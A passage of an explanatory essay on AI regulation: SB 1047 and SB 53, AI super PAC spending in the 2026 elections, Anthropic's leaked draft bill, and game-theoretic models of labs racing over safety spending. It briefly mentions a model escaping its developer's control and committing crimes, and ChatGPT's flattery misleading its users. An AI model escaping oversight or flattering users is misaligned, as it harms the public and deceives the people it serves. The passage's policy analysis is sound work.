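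Wiener limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer still controlled. The worry about lawsuits was better founded, because the original developer remained responsible for a modified model unless someone else had spent at least $10 million modifying it.

The laboratories disagreed about the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that Congress should handle frontier safety. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have applied to xAI. These companies would have faced similar costs, so commercial interest alone does not explain their positions well.

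Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, as investors had wanted, but his stated reason was nearly the opposite of their complaint. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could create "a false sense of security," since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A bill that met this objection would have reached more start-ups, so his explanation does not show that investors persuaded him.

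A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener that Anthropic endorsed. It mainly requires companies to disclose what they do about safety.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100m in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500m in annual revenue |
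| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, more for repeat violations | $1m per violation |

### The investors' case

Investors who oppose such laws have a serious argument. A large company can hire lawyers and safety staff to deal with each new rule, while a start-up with ten employees may have to take an engineer off its product. Each of the fifty states can write its own rules, and a company that sells software online may have to obey them all. Chinese laboratories are only months behind the American leaders and give many of their models away. If American rules delay American models, more of the world may build on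 Chinese ones, and a California law would do little to make those models safer.

The claim about small companies is hard to reconcile with the thresholds in both California bills. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 69 million hours to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, that would cost roughly $139 million, nearly 280 times Y Combinator's usual investment in a start-up. If anything, the thresholds exempt too much. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of V3, about a twenty-fifth of those 69 million hours. Safe Superintelligence could spend billions of dollars on compute and still avoid SB 53's heavier duties, because it has no revenue.

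Investors have a stronger case against laws that cover ordinary businesses. In 2024, Colorado passed a law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, which covered far smaller companies than SB 53 does. The state later postponed the date it would take effect.

State laws on frontier AI have so far duplicated one another more than they have conflicted. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours and California usually allows 15 days, so a company can satisfy both by meeting the shorter deadline. Conflicts may still arise because Illinois has its own law and other states are considering stricter ones.

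A national standard would end duplication among state AI laws, but opponents of those laws have also tried to override them without offering much to replace them. The Senate rejected one such attempt in July 2025, when it voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Neither California bill required a company to wait for government permission before releasing a model. If a stricter law imposed a three-month review and American laboratories were six months ahead of Chinese ones, the review would halve their lead, but only once, because they could work on the next model in the meantime. Since SB 53 took effect, American laboratories have kept releasing stronger models and Anthropic's revenue has multiplied. The disclosure law evidently did not slow them much, though a law with the power to stop a release might.

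### Leading the Future and Public First

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It started in August 2025 with about $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation (Moore, 2025, *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*). It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws.

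Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave the network $25 million, according to official filings cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. In the earlier example, a 1 percent fall in value cost the fund managers $20 million. Since Andreessen and Horowitz spent $50 million together, they must either expect a much larger loss or have motives besides money.

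Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which makes the money harder to follow. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, including a $20 million donation that Reuters reported in July 2026. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the company's money on elections, but this may restrict less than it seems to, because a group with $20 million for advocacy can spend more of its other donors'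 money on campaigns.

Smaller groups also support regulation. The Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists, and the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen funds the super PAC You Can Push Back. Chenoweth (2026) reported in *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* that companies and investors on both sides have also paid for campaigns in state elections. Even companies without venture investors can want influence over AI laws. Meta, for example, set up its own super PACs for state races in 2025.

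### The campaign against Alex Bores

The two networks spent more on Alex Bores's run for Congress than on any other race. Bores is a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him in the June 2026 Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3 million, which is 42 percent of what the networks spent on all congressional primaries.

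Bores finished second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future had defeated Bores while spending about half as much as its opponent, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the seat did not go to a critic of regulation. Bores later told The Intercept that all the money had raised AI's profile as a political issue, according to Bot Mutiny.

Other legislators who saw $8.1 million spent against a colleague may have quietly dropped bills, and no filing would record those decisions.

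### The November results

After the primary, Leading the Future became more cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end. Its largest spending in a competitive race was on the Senate election in South Carolina, where its candidate lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline."

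The table combines Stan's figures with those in White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. It leaves out safe seats.

| Race | AI groups' spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1m to $4.8m for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
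| Colorado, 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

Election results are a poor measure of what the money achieved, because super PACs choose their races and many prefer candidates who would win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that served as a model for Leading the Future, had a reported success rate of 92 percent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

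Losses are just as hard to interpret. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, so many of the Republicans whom AI groups supported might have lost regardless of spending. On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that opposition to data centres helped shape key races, so support from the AI industry may even have hurt some candidates. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

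### From donations to votes

Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter limits on political money, writes that corporations "tend to get the policies they bought and paid for." Donations and votes that favor donors often go together, but donors also look for politicians who already agree with them. Better evidence of influence would be a legislator changing position after a donation or a threat, or a comparison of similar legislators, only some of whom the networks targeted.

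So far, there is little sign that either side can get a law passed by spending money. Legislation in Congress has largely stalled, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Companies have therefore avoided strict national rules, which suits Leading the Future, but the state laws that the network wants Congress to override remain in place. Legislation might have stalled even without the donations, because Republicans in Congress were following President Trump, who had dismissed calls for regulation.

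### Anthropic's draft bill

Companies can also try to influence a law by helping to write it. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to override state AI laws and rely on voluntary cooperation between laboratories and the federal government. Anthropic has asked for binding rules, and in 2026 it gave a few congressional offices a draft bill based on its policy framework. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October, ten days before Anthropic released the prospectus for its IPO.

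Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, independent evaluators would check frontier laboratories and report any imminent danger from a model to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal court to block the model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026).

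Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that representatives from both parties had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, sets out their main objections:

- **Evaluators** could certify themselves, and the laboratories could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
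- **The court** would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.
- **State laws** on frontier AI, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, would give way to the federal one. States also could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.
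- **The Commerce Department** could not set or update standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests first but still prefers its draft bill to the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and the automation of AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Calvin as saying the bill made him "viscerally angry."

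Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that the thresholds came from California law, that courts should guard against abuse of a power to halt models, and that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state laws alone. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

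Mowshowitz replies that a government facing an irreversible danger should be able to block a model first and argue in court afterwards. The Commerce Department had in effect done this to Anthropic in June, when its export restrictions led the company to disable two models. Mowshowitz would prefer a formal procedure with a right to a quick appeal.

That episode and the Pentagon dispute gave Anthropic good reason to fear arbitrary government action. A law that makes a model harder to block would also protect shareholders, especially just before a listing. Either motive could explain the text, so the text alone cannot show which one mattered more. No account describes an investor asking for the bill.

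On 30 November Amodei published five principles for AI legislation and argued that technology companies should not regulate themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei said that he had not read the October draft, and that his staff had gone further than he intended and made the draft's override of state laws too broad. He now plans to lobby state and federal lawmakers in person.

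## Economic models of competition and spending on safety

Anthropic cites competition as its reason for not adopting the most expensive safeguards alone, and researchers have built mathematical models of this competition. They specify each company's goals and options, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no company would gain by changing only its own. Researchers can use these models to identify the conditions under which competition would make laboratories less careful, but not to show how real laboratories behave.

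### A race with one winner

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking more precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

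A team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's safe win at 1 − e. Armstrong and colleagues call e "enmity," but for companies it can mean the part of the prize that the runner-up misses.

Suppose two laboratories have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, both know this, and second place is worth half as much as first, so e is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.5, for an average value of about 0.5. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the follower, so it would rather cut. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety to 0.6, where the follower gets 0.3 either way and so no longer gains by undercutting.

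In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1:

| Capability gap | Value of second place | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Half of first place | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | Nothing | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | Half of first place | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | Nothing | 0.1 | 90% |

A larger prize for winning makes the leader less careful, and so does a closer rival. A leader whose advantage is at least e can be completely safe and still win.

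Adding competitors usually raises the risk of disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest possible capability. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2. More information also raises the risk. If the two teams learn each other's capabilities, the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent.

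These percentages mean little outside the example, because nobody knows how a laboratory's precautions translate into s. The model also has a single race with one permanent winner. Real laboratories release new AI models every few months, and many customers use several, so coming second is still worth a good deal.

Ownership of the laboratories could also affect how intensely they race. Microsoft and Nvidia hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have less reason than either company's founders to care which one wins, and their e in the model would be smaller. There is no evidence that either investor has used its influence to make the race less intense, though, and Nvidia sells more chips when laboratories hurry.

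### Impatience, shared danger and the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much each of three motives speeds up a race between AI laboratories. In the model, three laboratories pass through a "takeoff period" that begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Finishing earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all three.

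Delay reduces danger in this model because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives. Gan adds up the risk in each month to get a cumulative hazard, H, which corresponds to a catastrophe probability of 1 − e^(−H), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718. The benefit of waiting is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers H. A laboratory accepts the extra month only if that benefit is at least

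Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories and r is the monthly discount rate, a measure of impatience. The contest sensitivity, κ, measures how strongly a lead of one month improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. A rule that bound every laboratory equally would require a benefit of only r, because a delay shared by all would not change anyone's odds. In the main calibration, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and π is one half, so the threshold has these parts:

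| Reason to refuse a month's delay | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience | r | 0.25 |
| Danger that falls on the other laboratories | (N − 1)r | 0.50 |
| The contest for the prize | κ(N − 1)π | 7.50 |
| Total | Nr + κ(N − 1)π | 8.25 |

The danger to other laboratories appears as a multiple of r because each laboratory counts only a third of the hazard that its speed adds, but keeps the whole benefit of finishing sooner. Gan then compares the race with cases in which one or both of the competitive forces are missing:

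| Case | Compute spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each laboratory counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. If each laboratory already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only 39 percent. The share depends on the order of the two changes because the contest and the uncounted danger multiply each other's effects. The average across the two orders is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent.

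The contest's large share results partly from an assumption. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their compute on capability, then chose the value of κ that made this an equilibrium. The contest therefore accounts for whatever impatience and shared danger do not explain. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that chance is below about 11.8 percent, no value of κ makes spending half on capability an equilibrium. Surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10 percent, but their questions did not cover a takeoff at full speed, for which the figure should be higher.

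The calculation also counts only competing laboratories as "others". It leaves out injuries to the public, even for the common rule, so 69 months is the pace that would suit the companies' owners, and the public might well want a slower one.

In this calibration, one laboratory slowing down alone reduces the risk of catastrophe, which bears directly on Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause. If one of the three laboratories slows to the common-rule pace by itself, the other two cut the share of compute they use for capability from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. With a smaller prize, however, competitors can respond to modest restraint by speeding up.

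Spending more on safety also reduces risk less when nothing limits speed. When every laboratory raises its safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the racers increase their capability research to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Under a common rule on speed, the same increase in safety research lowers the risk to 4 percent. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits and set no limit on speed, so in the model the accord can reduce risk but not slow the race.

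### When two firms can hold back

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses a constant pace, so none can respond when another changes pace. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster can happen only while the most capable model is ahead of that knowledge. The firms can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

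Suppose a year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and safety knowledge advances at half that speed. If both firms race instead of pacing their development to safety knowledge, each makes an extra half-year of progress every year, which raises its own profit by 10 percent and lowers its rival's by 5 percent. Each firm's profit then grows about 5 percentage points faster. If being ahead of safety knowledge carries less than a 5 percent annual risk of disaster, racing is worth that risk to the firms and pacing cannot last.

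At a risk between 5 and 10 percent a year, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both pace. Both firms earn more on average if both pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. Above 10 percent, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. With profit effects α and β and safety speed g, the lower threshold is (1 − g)(α − β) and the upper is (1 − g)α.

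Danger can make profit-seeking firms cooperate, provided that they recognise it and that a disaster would ruin them too. But if safety knowledge has already fallen far behind, the leading firm keeps racing even in the pacing equilibrium, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because laboratories use new models internally before they release them, which gives a firm time to build a lead before its rival can respond. In the same example, with a discount rate of 15 percent and a 6 percent annual risk of disaster, the firms can keep pacing only if their internal models become public within about two years.

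This seems to contradict the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams become more dangerous when they know more about one another. The results differ because their model covers a single race, where a leader that learns its rival is close also learns how much safety it must give up to win. When the race continues, firms can also use what they know about one another to reward restraint and respond to cheating.

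### Companies that build on someone else's model

Many businesses that sell AI products rent a model from a laboratory. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analysed a supply chain in which several competing firms use one provider's model. The firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad advice about cancelling a booking. An agency can buy training data to reduce these errors.

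Suppose there are three agencies and a batch of safety data costs $1,000. If an agency buys k batches, its chatbot's errors lower its profit by $1.6 million divided by k. The other two agencies win some of the business it loses, and their combined profits rise by $700,000 divided by k. The industry therefore loses only $900,000 divided by k.

| Batches bought by an agency | Cost of data | Agency's loss from errors | Agency's total cost | Industry's loss from errors | Industry's total cost |
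|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $30,000 | $53,300 | $83,300 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
| 40 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 | $22,500 | $62,500 |

Each agency buys 40 batches because that minimises its own costs, although the three together would earn more if each bought 30. Part of what an agency gains from a safer chatbot comes at its competitors' expense, so competition makes it spend more. In Tsoy's model, an agency's loss from its own errors is (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times the industry's, where m is the number of firms and γ measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. The example has three firms and a γ of 0.56, so the factor is 16/9. The factor is larger when products are more similar.

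The model provider has the opposite problem and may buy too little safety data. In this example, it can buy data for $100 a batch. The data helps all three agencies but suits their work less well than their own, so n batches replace only √n batches of each agency's own data. If the provider buys 225 batches for $22,500, each agency can buy 15 fewer, which saves the three of them $45,000 in total. Buying 225 batches is best for the whole chain. But if the provider recovers only half the agencies' savings through its fees, its most profitable choice is about 56 batches, a quarter as many.

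The finished chatbots are equally safe in both cases, because the agencies make up the difference with their own, more expensive data. The provider's low spending makes products less safe only when its customers do no safety work themselves. A travel agency, for instance, is unlikely to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model, so the encouraging result about competition does not apply to them.

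A safety rule for one firm in a supply chain can also lead another to spend less on safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a provider and a specialist firm that share the revenue from a product. In its simplest example, with revenue split equally, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5. If the government requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, the provider can stop spending on safety because the specialist has to meet the requirement anyway. The product's safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.49, while the provider's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25 and the specialist's falls almost to zero.

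A stronger rule that covers both companies has the opposite effect. If the law requires a safety level of 0.5 from the provider and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn 0.25. Each company would have liked this bargain beforehand but could not trust the other to keep it without a law enforcing it.

Tsoy, who models costs and bargaining differently, finds no case in which a minimum standard lowers safety spending. Laufer and colleagues' result is therefore a warning about weak rules that apply only to the firms using a model, not about regulation in general. California's SB 53 does not fit this pattern because it covers the developers of the largest models.

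### Testing the general argument

The usual argument that commercial funding makes AI less safe has four premises:

1. Investors reward speed.
2. Safety work slows a company's releases.
3. Competitors will not wait.
4. Much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

If all of these are true, companies will spend less on safety than the public would want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents much of this argument, warning that a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors, and that companies may invest too little in preventing harm to third parties.

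The models are least informative about investors, because none of them includes investors. Each company maximises its own expected profit or payoff. Investors could still affect the results by making companies more impatient. Gan's calibration uses a discount rate equivalent to 3 percent a year. If investors wanted 20 percent a year, the rate at which Microsoft's projected return from OpenAI was due to grow, impatience and shared danger would account for 5 of the 8.25 points in the threshold. Competition would then need to account for only 3.25 points, instead of 7.5. How much of the haste comes from investors and how much from competition therefore depends on the discount rate, which Gan assumed.

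Impatience can also encourage firms to race in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where the risk grows as capability moves further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find it easier to hold back if they counted losses to society as well as their own. Directors of a public benefit corporation may count those losses, but the models cannot show whether they will.

Some safety work slows releases. Outside tests take time, and fixing the problems they find adds further delay. But alignment work can make a model easier to sell, and safety research need not delay new models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) shows that a laboratory can do this research with chips that would otherwise serve paying customers, instead of taking them from capability research. In one scenario, this reduces the value of the services customers receive during the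 takeoff period by 11.5 percent and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, without delaying capability.

Investors might dislike that option as much as a delay, since it sacrifices revenue. It may also burden customers more than necessary. Gan notes that in one laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At a laboratory like that, customers lose less for each reduction in risk if some of the chips come from capability research.

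The most disputed premise is whether competitors will wait. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that a company does better by accelerating whatever its competitors do, because it may capture the market if they hold back and may become obsolete if they accelerate and it does not. The paper cites OpenAI's changes of legal form to raise more capital as an example. Those changes show that OpenAI felt it needed money to keep up, but not that it would have raced against competitors who had stopped.

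*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examined the same premise in a model where a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is low compared with the profit from further progress, each firm continues whatever its rival does, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* predicts. When the risk is high, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops too, but if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both continue until disaster strikes. Faster detection does not always help, because it also tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

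At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. When Amodei called for slower development in September, Sam Altman and Elon Musk were among those who voiced support. Executives can make such statements without committing their companies to anything, so the statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do.

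Experimental evidence suggests that people cut corners on safety when they fear losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice brought faster progress and more immediate reward but added to a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Participants' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and a fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so a taste for risk does not fully explain them. Each participant's risk fell only on that participant, so the experiment does not test how people behave when one player's unsafe choices can ruin everyone. A company's board may also behave differently from an individual.

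### Harm to customers and harm to everyone else

The premise that harm falls on outsiders is true of only some AI risks. Trout separates accidents that harm a company's customers, such as a coding agent introducing a bug and shutting down a customer's systems, from accidents that harm third parties, such as a model escaping during testing and committing crimes against people who never used it.

Competition can make products safer when the people at risk choose the product themselves, because they can switch suppliers. Some economic models predict that companies selling very similar products will spend too much on safety to win one another's customers. When products differ more, companies behave more like monopolists and may spend too little.

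This depends on customers being able to judge safety. Trout finds that care usually falls further below the ideal level as safety becomes harder to see. ChatGPT's flattery is a good example, because it misled the company's own customers, and many of them liked it. More competitors also make it harder to recover the upfront cost of safety research, because each company sells less.

Customers have less reason to leave a company when its products harm outsiders instead of them. The company then takes care mainly because of law, reputation or its own values, and liability does not deter much when the damage would far exceed what the company could pay. The firms that Fudenberg and Koh model sometimes hold back because a catastrophe would destroy them too. They would have less reason to do so if an accident would kill many people but leave them in business.

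Financial pressure can make companies less careful. In research that Trout reviews, companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. A company that is more likely to fail from poor sales than from lawsuits has a strong reason to spend less on precautions, because the savings help it survive. This may apply to AI laboratories with large fixed compute bills, although the evidence comes from older industries such as airlines. There is less evidence on the effect of competition itself. One study found that more concentrated industries invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it.

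### What nobody has measured

None of these models uses observed values for its most important numbers. Nobody has measured how much a one-month lead improves a laboratory's chance of dominating the market, or how much more first place is worth than second. It is also unknown what share of the benefit from its safety work a model provider recovers in higher prices, or how investors' demands affect a laboratory's willingness to wait.

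Researchers could estimate some of these numbers. They could compare customers' spending before and after a competitor's release to get some idea of how much a short lead is worth. Anthropic's shares now trade every day, so the change in their price when the company postpones a model could give a rough estimate of what investors think the delay will cost. Other news on the same day would make any single case hard to interpret.

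It is much harder to estimate how much an extra month of safety work reduces the chance of catastrophe, because no AI catastrophe of the kind in these models has happened. Gan's comparison between racing and a common rule depends more on that number than on anything about investors. In Gan's model, if safety researchers learned nothing useful during a delay, waiting would only prolong the danger, so laboratories would not slow down whether they were racing or following a common rule.
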